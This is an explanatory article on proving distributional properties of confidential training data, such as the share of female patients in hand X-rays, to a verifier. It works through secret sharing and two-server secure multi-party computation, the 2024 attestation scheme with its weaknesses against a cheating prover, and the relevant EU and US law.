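# Proving properties of confidential training data with secret sharing and secure multi-party training, and what it costs

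## What a verifier wants to know about confidential training data

Property attestation lets whoever trained a model prove a fact about the model or its training data to an outsider who does not see the data. Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand, and a regulator wants to know whether enough of the training X-rays came from women and girls. If nearly all of them came from male patients, the model may do worse on female patients. The company that trained the model could show the regulator its images and patient records, but it may not be free to do so because the records are medical data and the collection has commercial value. The regulator only needs to know whether the share of X-rays from female patients is high enough, and to have some reason to believe the answer even if the company would like to lie.

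*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea of proving properties of confidential data to machine learning. In one of its test cases, the property to prove is the share of female patients in a set of hand X-rays. The paper calls the company the prover and the regulator the verifier, but the verifier can also be a customer who is thinking of buying the model. The prover will cooperate because it wants the approval or the sale. Duddu and colleagues assume that it will even give the verifier the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves, but will keep the training data secret.

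### Properties of a whole dataset

The facts at issue are distributional properties, which are statistics of a dataset as a whole. The usual one is a ratio. Give each record a bit b that is 1 if the record has the attribute value of interest (here, female) and 0 if it does not. For N records the property is then

p = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N) / N.

If 420 of 1,000 X-rays come from female patients, p is 0.42. The definition that Duddu and colleagues borrow from earlier work also allows a ratio between two groups, such as females to males, which for the same X-rays would be 420/580, or about 0.72. The two sides therefore have to agree on which ratio they mean, as well as on the value the verifier requires. For X-rays, Duddu and colleagues considered shares of female patients from 0.2 to 0.8. For a graph of citations between computer science papers, they instead used the mean node degree, which is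 the average number of citation links per paper, and considered required values from 9 to 17.

The definition has two limits. First, the sex of an X-ray patient is recorded in the metadata that accompany the image, so checking the ratio only checks those labels, and a trainer who relabels male patients as female changes p without changing any images. Second, a model trained on a perfectly balanced dataset can still err more often on one half of it. Fairness, as Duddu and colleagues use the word, concerns the model's predictions, for instance whether its false positive rate is the same for different groups, and must be measured separately. They treat a suitable distribution in the training data as a prerequisite for fairness, which seems reasonable.

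The word "attestation" comes from trusted computing, a field that builds hardware to prove what software a machine is running. In ordinary remote attestation, a machine computes a short fingerprint of its software, signs it with a key that the hardware protects, and sends it to a verifier, who compares it with the fingerprint of the one correct configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed in 2004 that the verifier should instead check whether the machine has a stated security property, whatever its configuration. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for computers. A trusted authority supplies reference fingerprints for configurations that have the property, and the verifier looks for the machine's fingerprint among them. This does not work well for training data, because no authority could list every acceptable collection of X-rays in advance. Somebody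 has to compute the property from the data, and it is hard to say who can do that.

### What the law asks for

The strongest outside reason to want such proofs is the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 3 of the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, with regard to the people or groups on whom the system will be used. The 2021 draft was stricter on paper because it lacked the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible".

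Paragraph 3 does not define "appropriate" with a number, so the maker of an X-ray model cannot tell from it whether 42% female patients is enough. A regulator, a technical standard or a customer has to set a required value before anyone can attest to it. The paragraph also lets a provider meet the requirement with a combination of datasets. A company with data from two hospitals, one with 20% female patients and the other with 70%, may comply once it pools the data, and its attestation would have to be computed over the pooled data.

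None of this binds anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the act, including some in employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by European safety legislation, it applies from 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the later date applies to a hospital's X-ray model if it counts as a high-risk device. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August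 2030 in any case.

The United States has only proposed legislation. Duddu and colleagues cited the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which did not pass the House of Representatives; LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) records no step after its referral to a subcommittee. Members of both chambers introduced a new version in 2025. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would require large companies that use automated systems for important decisions, including those in health care, to document "the representativeness of the dataset and how this factor was measured" and to record any assumption about the population on which they use the system. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) showed the House version still in committee at the end of August 2026.

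Neither the European article nor the American bill prescribes a cryptographic or other technical method for showing that training data meet its requirements. The bill mentions secure multi-party computation, the technique at the centre of the 2024 scheme, but only in a list of privacy technologies whose use a company should assess and document. Most of this documentation stays inside the company. The Federal Trade Commission receives a summary report, which must include where the data came from and why the company chose them, but not how representative they are. A company could therefore comply with the current bill without proving the composition of its data to anyone. The legal case for attestation depends on a guess that regulators will eventually require evidence instead of documentation.

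### Four requirements, and why the simple answers fail

Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for a property attestation. It must preserve confidentiality, so that neither the verifier nor any other party learns anything more about the training data. It must be effective, meaning that it correctly identifies whether the data meet the required value, with acceptably low rates of false acceptance (passing a prover who should fail) and false rejection (failing one who should pass). It must be robust, so that false acceptances stay rare even when the prover cheats. Robustness doesn't cover false rejections because a prover gains nothing by making itself fail. It must also be efficient, requiring no more computation and communication than the parties can accept.

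Handing over the data fails the first requirement, and European law can also prohibit it. The European Union lets providers process special categories of personal data, such as health and ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that no other party gets access to the data. A company that used its patients' ethnic origin on that basis could not pass the same column to a customer for checking. The condition does not mention secret shares, so it is unclear whether sending random-looking fragments of the column to an outside server would count as a transfer. Hiring an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement also fails the first requirement, because the auditor would still see all the data.

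Disclosure also fails on robustness, though this is less obvious. A company with a badly skewed training set can assemble a second, balanced one and disclose that instead. The verifier would find that 50% of the patients are female but learn nothing about the data used to train the model.

A signed statement, by contrast, reveals only the number in it and costs almost nothing. But the signature only proves who made the statement. A company whose training data has 10% female patients can sign a statement claiming 50%, and an honest company that has miscounted will also sign the wrong figure. Penalties for false statements may deter lying, and much of regulation works this way in practice, but the verifier can't tell a true statement from a false one until the data comes to light some other way.

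For Duddu and colleagues, confidentiality means that the attestation keeps the training records themselves hidden, but it does not stop a verifier from studying the model. A model's weights carry traces of the training data, and researchers have built "property inference attacks" that estimate the share of women in a training set from the weights alone. A verifier who holds the weights could try this for properties that the prover never agreed to reveal. Duddu and colleagues trust the verifier not to do this.

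In more recent work, Chantasantitam and colleagues keep two requirements from the 2024 list: efficiency and security against false attestations by a malicious prover. They add that a scheme should scale to large numbers of provers and verifiers, handle many kinds of property, and produce evidence that a verifier can check without a live exchange with the prover. The properties they consider include not only the make-up of a dataset but also the fine-tuning of language models and even single chat sessions. A protocol that works once, for one X-ray model and one regulator, could meet the 2024 list but not this one.

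### Two claims to prove

The trick with the second, balanced dataset shows that "the model's training data contain enough women" combines two claims, that a certain dataset has the required property and that the trainer produced this model from that dataset. Duddu and colleagues require proof of both, because otherwise a prover could pass the check on the data and then change the data before training.

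Proof that a dataset has some property is of little use to a verifier without proof that the model was trained on it, because the dataset may have no connection with the model. Proof of training alone is also of little use, since it leaves the dataset's composition unknown. Both proofs must also cover exactly the same records, which the 2024 scheme ensures by using a single set of secret-shared data for both the check and the training.

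The claims take very different amounts of work to prove. Proving the first requires adding up one column of bits and comparing the total with a threshold. The most direct way to prove the second is to train the model again under supervision, which means repeating the same steps many times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network to get predictions. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those predictions are. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little. In the update, the computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. For the hand X-rays, Duddu and colleagues added three small layers on top of a network that others had already trained to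 extract features from images. They trained those layers for 100 epochs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and a learning rate of 0.001. That takes a hundred passes over the whole dataset, with many multiplications for each image, whereas counting the female patients takes one pass over one column.

### Who computes, and how they may behave

If the prover did this work alone, the verifier would have no reason to believe the result, but the verifier cannot do it either because it is not allowed to see the data. One way around this is secure multi-party computation (MPC), a protocol in which several parties compute a function of private inputs and learn only the agreed output. In the 2024 scheme, two outside servers do the computing. The prover splits each number in its dataset into two secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that reveal the original only when combined, and sends one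 share to each server.

An MPC protocol's guarantees depend on how badly its participants are assumed to behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for example by sending false values to change the result. Servers are non-colluding if they do not pool their shares. Protocols that withstand malicious parties need more computation and communication than protocols for semi-honest ones.

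Duddu and colleagues assume that the prover may be malicious, because it has something to gain from a false pass. They assume the verifier is semi-honest, because a buyer has no reason to sabotage the test of a model it wants but might well be curious about the data. They also assume that the two servers are semi-honest and do not collude, and much of the scheme's security depends on this assumption.

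## How two servers compute on secret-shared numbers

The two servers in the 2024 scheme have to check the data and train the model using only their shares. Adding shared numbers takes no communication. Multiplying them takes one exchange of messages and comparing them takes several, which is the main reason counting patients takes few resources and training a network takes many.

### Splitting a number into shares

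All the arithmetic takes place modulo some number Q, so that results wrap around and always lie between 0 and Q − 1. With Q = 1,000, only the last three digits of a sum count. To share x = 7, the prover draws a random number from 0 to 999, say x₁ = 412, and computes x₂ = 7 − 412 + 1,000 = 595. It sends 412 to the first server and 595 to the second. Anyone who has both can add them and get 1,007, which is 7 modulo 1,000. This is additive secret sharing:

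x = x₁ + x₂ mod Q.

The first server learns nothing about the secret from 412, because the prover picked that number at random. The second server's 595 depends on the secret but reveals nothing about it either. The server would also hold 595 if the secret were 8 and the prover had drawn 413, or if the secret were 900 and the prover had drawn 305. Each possible secret goes with exactly one value of x₁, and all 1,000 values are equally likely, so 595 is no evidence for one secret over another. A faster computer would not help, since the missing information is on the other server. Ordinary encryption is weaker in this respect, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key.

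This guarantee requires a fresh random number for every value. If the prover used the same x₁ for two patients, the second server could subtract its two shares and learn the difference between the secrets. The numbers must also be truly random, and in practice they often are not. CrypTen, the software library that Duddu and colleagues used for their experiments, makes its shares from pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a short random seed (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021, *CRYPTEN*). Secrecy then depends on nobody having the computing power to work back to the seed.

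Real systems usually use Q = 2⁶⁴, because a 64-bit processor already discards whatever overflows 64 bits. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers. With Q = 1,000, for example, 500 through 999 represent negative numbers, and −7 becomes 993.

### Adding without messages

Let y = 3 have the shares 150 and 853. To add x and y, the first server computes 412 + 150 = 562 and the second computes 595 + 853 = 1,448, which is 448 modulo 1,000. These are valid shares of the answer, since 562 + 448 = 1,010, which is 10 modulo 1,000. The servers do not exchange anything. They can count the female patients in a dataset the same way, with each server adding up its own column of shares to get a share of the total.

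Multiplying by a public constant is just as easy. To compute 3x, each server triples its share modulo 1,000. This gives 236 and 785, which add up to 1,021, or 21 modulo 1,000. Only one server adds a public constant to its share, because otherwise the constant would be counted twice.

The servers can also do any combination of these steps without communicating, including multiplying a secret matrix by a public one. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a neural network that predicts how strongly a secret drug candidate binds to a protein. The network's weights are public, so the servers carry out about 2.6 million multiplications per drug without sending a message. Secure training also hides the weights from the servers, so most of its multiplications involve two secret numbers and cannot be done this way.

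### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

The product of two shared numbers expands to

xy = (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

The first server can compute x₁y₁ and the second can compute x₂y₂, but each of the two middle terms needs one factor from each server. If the servers exchanged their shares, they would learn x and y.

The usual solution goes back to Beaver, in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (1991), who wanted protocols with as few rounds and as small messages as possible. Before the computation starts, the servers receive shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. Neither server knows any of the three. For the multiplication, each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The servers send each other the results, so that both learn d = x − a and e = y − b. Since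 x = a + d and y = b + e,

xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Both servers now know d and e and hold shares of a, b and c. The remaining steps are additions and multiplications by public constants, which each server can do alone.

With x = 7, y = 3, a = 5, b = 2 and c = 10, the servers open d = 2 and e = 1, and the product is 10 + 2·2 + 1·5 + 2·1 = 21. The shares look like this:

| Value | First server | Second server | Sum modulo 1,000 |
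|---|---|---|---|
| x | 412 | 595 | 7 |
| y | 150 | 853 | 3 |
| a | 640 | 365 | 5 |
| b | 77 | 925 | 2 |
| c | 301 | 709 | 10 |
| d = x − a | 772 | 230 | 2 |
| e = y − b | 73 | 928 | 1 |
| xy | 97 | 924 | 21 |

The first server gets its share of the product from 301 + 2·77 + 1·640 + 2·1 = 1,097, and the second from 709 + 2·925 + 1·365 = 2,924. Only the first server adds the term d·e.

Opening d does not reveal x. The number a could have been anything from 0 to 999, so a server learns only that x is 2 more than a number it does not know. Each multiplication needs a new triple, because if the servers used the same a to mask a second number x′, they could subtract the two opened values and find x − x′.

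With 64-bit numbers, each server sends 128 bits per multiplication, 64 for its part of d and 64 for its part of e. Servers can send much less data when multiplying matrices because, as Knott and colleagues point out, the same derivation holds if x, y, a and b are matrices and c is the matrix product of a and b. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices involves a million multiplications of single numbers. Each server would send two million numbers (16 megabytes) with a separate triple for each multiplication, but sends only 20,000 numbers (160 kilobytes) with one matrix triple.

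In CrypTen, a third party, often called the dealer, makes the triples and sends shares of them to the servers. The dealer never receives any data and can finish its work before the data exist, but the servers have to trust it to make correct triples and not reveal them to either server. The servers can also make the triples themselves, for example with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without the sender finding out which. Both methods take more work than using a dealer. When Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, adapted a language model to new tasks on secret shares, preparing the triples added about a quarter to the communication, even with a dealer.

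### Fractions, and a rare but large error

Shares are whole numbers, while a network's weights and gradients are fractions. Computers normally store fractions in floating-point form, but floating-point arithmetic on shares is slow, so MPC systems use a fixed-point encoding. They multiply each number by 2^f and round to the nearest integer. CrypTen uses f = 16 by default, so the scale factor is 65,536 and 1.5 becomes 98,304.

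The encoding is coarse for very small numbers. A learning rate of 0.001 becomes 66, which stands for about 0.00101, and anything smaller than about 0.000008 becomes zero. This matters in training because many gradients are tiny. Xie and colleagues measured a 15.7% error in their language model's gradient relative to ordinary floating-point training. The error fell to 0.54% when they multiplied the values by 256 at the start of the gradient calculation and divided by 256 at the end.

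Multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scale factors. In encoded form, 1.5 × 1.5 is 98,304 × 98,304 = 9,663,676,416, which is 2.25 × 2³². The servers have to divide this by 2¹⁶ to get 147,456, the correct code for 2.25. Without this division, called truncation, the scale would grow with every multiplication until the numbers no longer fitted into 64 bits.

Two servers cannot divide a shared number by each dividing its own share. Take Q = 1,000 again, and let the servers divide x = 70 by 10. If the shares are 412 and 658, dividing each and dropping the remainder gives 41 + 65 = 106 instead of 7. The shares add up to 1,070, so a tenth of the extra 1,000 stays in the result. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) introduced a fix that requires no messages between the servers. The first server divides as before. The second server negates its share modulo 1,000, which turns 658 into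 342, then divides to get 34, and negates again to get 966. Now 41 + 966 = 1,007, which is 7 modulo 1,000. Rounding can make the last digit wrong by one, which rarely matters.

Occasionally the result is badly wrong. If the shares of 70 are 30 and 40, the first server gets 3, the second gets 904, and the sum is 907. For positive x, this happens whenever the first share is smaller than x. Here, 70 of the 1,000 possible first shares are smaller than x, so the chance of failure is x/Q, or 7%.

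In a 64-bit system the chance is far smaller. The encoded product is |x|·2^(2f), and Xie and colleagues estimate the probability of failure as

|x|·2^(2f) / 2⁶³,

which for f = 16 is |x|·2⁻³¹. This is twice the x/Q that Knott and colleagues give, so it is on the cautious side. It amounts to about one failure in 2.1 billion for a product of 1, and one in 2.1 million for a product of 1,000. But when truncation fails, the decoded result is wrong by about 2³², or more than four billion.

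Many two-party systems treat this risk as negligible, according to Knott and colleagues. That seems fair for a single prediction, but one training step truncates millions of numbers, and a single failure can spoil all the weights. Xie and colleagues found failures in about 10% of training steps on the task with the shortest texts and in about half on the task with the longest. In one run of 100 steps, 38 contained a failure. The model's accuracy was 52.7%, close to guessing, when they kept those steps and 65.7% when they discarded them. These failures would be less frequent in a small network with small values. Exact truncation protocols prevent them but require extra messages for every product.

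### Comparing two numbers

To test whether at least 400 X-rays come from female patients, the servers subtract 400 from the shared count and check whether the result is negative. The subtraction requires no communication between the servers, but the check is hard because neither share alone reveals the sign. For example, with Q = 1,000 and a first share of 412, the second share is 595 if the secret is 7 and 581 if it is −7.

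When Q is a power of two, the first binary digit of a number is 1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise. But the servers hold the digits of the two shares, and the first digit of the shares' sum depends on carries from the lower digits. For example, with four-bit numbers, Q = 16 and the numbers from 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1. The shares 6 (0110 in binary) and 7 (0111) both begin with 0, but their sum is 13 (1101), which begins with 1 and stands for the secret −3.

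CrypTen finds the sign by adding the two shares bit by bit, without revealing any of the bits. Each server splits every bit of its own share into two random-looking bits and gives one of them to the other server. The original bit is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two, which is the same as their sum modulo 2. The servers then run the shared bits through a Boolean circuit, a fixed sequence of logical operations that adds two binary numbers. If p and q are the bits in one position and k is the carry from the position below, then

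sum bit = p XOR q XOR k

next carry = (p AND q) XOR (k AND (p XOR q)).

XOR is addition modulo 2, so each server can compute it alone. AND is multiplication modulo 2, so it uses up a triple of shared bits and takes a communication round. At the end, the servers keep only their shares of the first bit. They then use one more round, and a random bit that the dealer has shared in both forms, to convert these into ordinary additive shares for further arithmetic.

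The carries make this slow. If the servers work through the positions in order, each carry has to wait for the one before it, and a 64-bit addition takes about 64 rounds. CrypTen normally uses a faster circuit called a carry-lookahead adder. For each block of neighbouring positions, this circuit computes whether the block produces a carry itself and whether it would pass on a carry from below. It can then merge neighbouring blocks in pairs. The blocks double in length at each step, from 1 position to 2, then 4, and so on up to 64, which takes log₂ 64 = 6 steps. This circuit uses more memory and requires the servers to send more bits.

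*SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 64-bit comparison takes seven rounds and 3,456 bits of communication. Xie and colleagues report the same amount, as 432 bytes. Both figures appear to count traffic in both directions, so each server sends about 1,728 bits, 13.5 times as much as for a multiplication.

Two methods reduce this. The first is to compare shorter numbers. If a value is known to be small, the servers can drop the upper bits of their shares and compare the rest. Xie and colleagues report 88 bytes for a comparison on 16-bit shares, about a fifth of what full-length shares need. A count of fewer than 32,768 X-rays fits into 16 bits with its sign, so a property check could use this method.

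The second method, function secret sharing, replaces the circuit with material that the dealer prepares in advance. The dealer draws a random mask r and gives the servers shares of it. The servers open x + r, which reveals nothing about x. They can then find the sign of x by comparing this public number with a secret threshold that depends on r. To keep the threshold hidden, the dealer splits the comparison into two keys in advance and gives one to each server. Each server applies its key to the public number and gets a share of the answer. In the version that Pentyala and colleagues used, this method takes one round and 64 bits per server, plus another round and 128 bits to turn the answer into additive shares. However, the dealer must supply more than a kilobyte of key material for each comparison, and each server must perform 63 encryption steps in sequence.

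### Rounds and bandwidth

Messages cost time in two ways. In every round, a server has to wait for the other's message to arrive, however short it is. Every bit also takes up some of the connection's bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second. Pentyala and colleagues write the running time as

time ≈ computing time + rounds × latency + bytes sent / bandwidth,

where latency is the time a message needs to travel from one server to the other.

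Suppose two distant servers have a latency of 20 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 200 megabits per second. A single comparison with the bit circuit takes 140 milliseconds of waiting and about 9 microseconds of sending data. If the servers make a million independent comparisons, they can send all the messages for each round together, so they still wait only 140 milliseconds. But each server sends 216 megabytes, which takes 8.6 seconds. The running time of a single comparison therefore depends mainly on the number of rounds, while that of a million depends mainly on the amount of data. This difference matters because a property check needs very few comparisons and training needs a great many.

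A comparison that depends on earlier results cannot share rounds with the comparisons that produce them. To find the largest of 76 numbers, the servers compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes 75 comparisons in seven successive stages. The drug predictor makes 12,624 comparisons per drug in 12 stages. With a bit circuit that handles the carries one at a time, the predictor needed 1,549 rounds, and each server sent 13.2 megabytes per drug. Function secret sharing reduced this to 37 rounds and 0.505 megabytes. When Pentyala and colleagues processed many drugs together, the drugs shared the 37 rounds, but the data for each drug still had to cross the network. On a connection of one gigabit per second, communication therefore took at least about 8.5 milliseconds per drug, regardless of batch size or processor speed.

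The table lists the communication each operation on 64-bit numbers requires, excluding what the dealer sends beforehand. The bit-circuit figures follow *SecP-Tuning*, with its total halved to count one server's messages, and the others follow Pentyala and colleagues.

| Operation | Rounds | Bits each server sends |
|---|---|---|
| Add two shared numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by a public constant | 0 | 0 |
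| Truncate locally | 0 | 0 |
| Open a shared number | 1 | 64 |
| Multiply two shared numbers | 1 | 128 |
| Compare, with function secret sharing | 2 | 192 |
| Compare, with a bit circuit | 7 | about 1,728 |

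## The attestation protocol: checking the data, then training on the same shares

Two servers can carry out the 2024 scheme using only addition, multiplication and comparison on shares. Duddu and colleagues describe it in five steps.

1. The prover splits every number in its training data into two shares and sends one to each server. It does the same with the initial weights, which are the network's weights before training starts.
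2. The servers run the property check on their shares of the data. Each gets a share of the verdict v, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The servers train the network on the same shares of the data. Each gets a share of every final weight.
4. Both servers send their shares of the verdict and the weights to the verifier.
5. The verifier adds the shares and so learns the verdict and obtains the trained model.

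The prover does nothing after step 1 and never holds a share of the verdict, so it cannot alter the verdict in transit. The verifier takes no part until step 4, so even a hostile verifier could not bias the computation towards a false rejection. The servers do not see the data or the weights, but they learn the number of records, the network architecture and the training settings, which they need to run the training.

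### Counting on shares

Duddu and colleagues describe the property check, which they call DistCheck, as a secure sum followed by a comparison. Suppose the dataset has five X-rays with the attribute bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means female, and the rule is that at least half the patients must be female. With Q = 1,000, the shares could look like this:

| Record | Bit | First server | Second server |
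|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 318 | 683 |
| 2 | 0 | 904 | 96 |
| 3 | 1 | 57 | 944 |
| 4 | 1 | 661 | 340 |
| 5 | 0 | 229 | 771 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 3 | 169 | 834 |

Each server adds up its own column. The two sums, 169 and 834, are shares of the count, since 169 + 834 = 1,003, which is 3 modulo 1,000.

The servers could now divide the count by 5 and compare the result with 0.5, but this would bring in fractions and rounding, and a borderline dataset could end up on the wrong side. It is simpler to multiply the rule out. At least half the patients are female exactly when

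2 · count − N ≥ 0.

Both servers double their sums, and the first also subtracts N = 5. This gives 333 and 668, which add up to 1,001, or 1 modulo 1,000. The servers then use the comparison protocol to find the sign without revealing the number. Since 1 is not negative, they get shares of v = 1. With one fewer woman, the result would have been 2 · 2 − 5 = −1 and the dataset would have failed.

The same method works for any required fraction r/s, because count/N ≥ r/s means s · count − r · N ≥ 0. For a minimum of 42%, the servers test whether 50 · count − 21 · N ≥ 0. For a ratio of females to males, they replace N with the secret number of males, which avoids dividing by a secret number. For a range such as 40% to 60%, they make two comparisons and multiply the results.

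### Checking that every entry is a bit

The prover can break this check by sharing values other than 0 and 1. Suppose all five patients are male and the prover shares the entries 0, 0, 7, 0, 0. The servers get a count of 7, compute 2 · 7 − 5 = 9, and pass a dataset with no women in it. Neither server can detect this, because a share of 7 looks just like a share of 1.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes this attack on systems that collect statistics from many phones, where one malicious phone can add any number to the total. A property attestation is more vulnerable because a single party supplies all the entries and wants the total to be high.

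To prevent the attack, the servers can test every entry b with the equation

b(b − 1) = 0,

which holds for 0 and 1 but not for 7, since 7 · 6 = 42. They compute the product with one Beaver triple per record and open it. Opening it reveals nothing about an honest prover's data, because the result is 0 for both valid values. The test takes two rounds for the whole column, and each server sends 24 bytes per record.

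Checking that b(b − 1) = 0 proves that b is a bit only for some moduli. Modulo 1,000, 376 and 625 would also pass, because 376 · 375 = 141,000 and 625 · 624 = 390,000 both wrap around to 0. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh work modulo a prime, where a product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0. The usual modulus of 2⁶⁴ is also safe, because only one of b and b − 1 is even, so 2⁶⁴ divides their product only if it divides the even one.

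However, CrypTen's fixed-point encoding turns 1 into 2¹⁶ (65,536), and the equivalent test on encoded numbers, b(b − 2¹⁶) = 0, has false solutions such as b = 2⁴⁸, which would count as about 4.3 billion female patients. The prover should therefore share the attribute column as plain integers. If the training uses encoded values, the servers can multiply the column by 2¹⁶ without exchanging any messages.

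Duddu and colleagues describe a check that consists only of additions and a comparison, so servers that followed the description exactly would pass the dataset with the 7. Duddu and colleagues concede that MPC cannot stop a prover from entering the wrong data, but argue that this does no harm because any dataset that passes has the required property. This argument holds only if every entry is a valid bit.

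Because the prover knows the data, it can also do most of the checking work. In Prio, the party that submits the data does all the multiplications itself. It fits a polynomial f through the left-hand factors and a polynomial g through the right-hand factors, then sends the servers shares of the product h = f · g. The servers test whether f(r) · g(r) = h(r) at a random point r, which takes one secure multiplication regardless of the number of entries. For M multiplications, a false h can agree with f · g at 2M points at most. With 10,000 entries and a 64-bit prime, a false h would pass the test about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

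Numeric attributes need a range check. A prover can share the seven binary digits of a patient's age separately, and once the servers have tested that each digit is a bit, the age must lie between 0 and 127. But this means sending several numbers in place of one. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) puts the extra communication at 16 times the original or more for long lists of numbers. In its method, the servers instead check that the sum of the squares is small. A large entry would make the sum large, unless the sum wraps around the modulus. Modulo 997, for example, the square of 100 is 30. To catch this, the servers also multiply the entries by random factors of −1, 0 or 1, add them up, and check that the total is small. The extra communication falls to 22% for 10,000 numbers and to about 0.5% for a million. A verifier could use such a test to rule out absurd values in the X-ray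 images themselves.

### Means, variances and tests of fit

A regulator may care about more than one proportion. To check that the mean age is at least 10, the servers add up the ages and test whether the sum minus 10N is negative. The variance takes one multiplication per record to square the ages and one more to square their sum. It is at most v exactly when

vN² − N · Σx² + (Σx)² ≥ 0.

For the ages 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 and a limit of 10, this gives 250 − 1,800 + 1,600 = 50, so the data pass, as they should with a variance of 8.

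A test of fit compares a whole distribution with a target, such as the age distribution in a national census. The classical one is Pearson's χ² test, which sorts the records into buckets and adds up

(count_j − N · p_j)² / (N · p_j)

over all buckets j, where p_j is the target share for bucket j. The data fail if the total is too large.

Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023), in *HOLMES*, built a library of such tests for organisations that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. They use no outside servers. The organisations run the MPC themselves, and the protocol stays secure even if all but one of them are malicious and work together. MPC protocols this strong are slow, so Chang and colleagues use them as little as possible. Each organisation computes the statistics of its own data in the ordinary way and then gives the others a zero-knowledge proof that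 the result is correct, which reveals nothing else. To prove that the mean of N values is 12.34 to two decimal places, for example, it proves that

1,234 · N ≤ 100 · Σx < 1,235 · N.

The organisations need MPC only to combine statistics from different datasets, for instance to compare two means.

Tests on several attributes at once are harder because the number of buckets multiplies with each attribute. Chang and colleagues wanted to test age, job, marital status and education together in a set of bank marketing records, which made 37,500 buckets. To hide which bucket a record belongs to, a direct method has to go through every bucket for every record. This took about 10⁵ seconds, or more than a day.

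They replaced the 37,500 counts with 200 totals. For each total, a pseudorandom function assigns +1 or −1 to every bucket, and the organisation adds up the signs of its records' buckets. These totals are enough to estimate how far the counts are from their targets. Suppose three counts differ from their targets by 3, −1 and −2, so the sum of squares is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Adding the differences with random signs gives 0, ±2, ±4 or ±6, with each size equally likely, and the average of the squares is (0 + 4 + 16 + 36)/4 = 14. The average over 200 random choices of signs therefore comes close to the true sum of squares, however many buckets there are. The method leaves out the division by N · p_j, so it needs a different limit for passing. The target must also be public, as Chang and colleagues note in their conference slides.

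With four attributes of 25 values each, the 200 totals made the test about 10,000 times faster than the direct method. Using zero-knowledge proofs instead of general MPC made histograms 5 to 11 times faster but means and variances only 2 to 3 times faster, although the paper's summary gives a speedup of more than 10 times for classical tests. The full set of tests on the marketing data ran 77 to 264 times faster than in general MPC, with larger gains for more participants. These comparisons are with MPC that withstands a malicious majority. Two semi-honest servers can add up a column with almost no overhead, so the 2024 scheme would gain little from HOLMES on a simple proportion, but it could use the 200 totals for tests on several attributes.

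Statistical tests also leave some room for cheating, unlike exact rules such as "at least half". Chang and colleagues altered one organisation's data step by step, each time moving a value up or down by 1. On simulated data, the data failed the χ² tests only after about 5% of the values had been altered, and the tests of the mean only after about 10%.

### Why the servers must train on the same shares

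If the prover could send new shares before step 3, it could share a balanced dataset for the property check and a skewed one for the training. Both computations would be correct, and the verifier would receive a pass along with a model trained mostly on male patients. The servers prevent this by keeping the shares from step 1 and using them for both the check and the training. They don't need any extra cryptography, because two shares determine the number they add up to.

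HOLMES cannot do it this way, because the zero-knowledge proofs and the MPC store the data in different forms. Each organisation therefore has to show that it loaded the same values x₁, …, x_N into both. After loading, the participants jointly draw a random number β, and the organisation has to show that

ρ = r + x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_Nβ^N

comes out the same in both, where r is a random number that hides the data. If even one value differs, the two results agree for at most N choices of β. With a 62-bit prime and the 41,188 records that each bank contributed in the marketing test, a swap would go unnoticed less than once in a hundred trillion attempts. The check took under a hundredth of a second.

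Using the same shares still leaves a gap in the 2024 scheme, because the prover also supplies the initial weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a trainer can easily fake a training history by declaring that the weights started at their final values. In the 2024 scheme, a prover could train a model on skewed data, share its weights as the "initial" ones, and have the servers train the model a little more on balanced data. The prover also chooses the training settings, so it could set a learning rate so small that the fixed-point encoding rounds it to zero and the weights never change. Neither server would notice from its shares that the weights came from earlier training.

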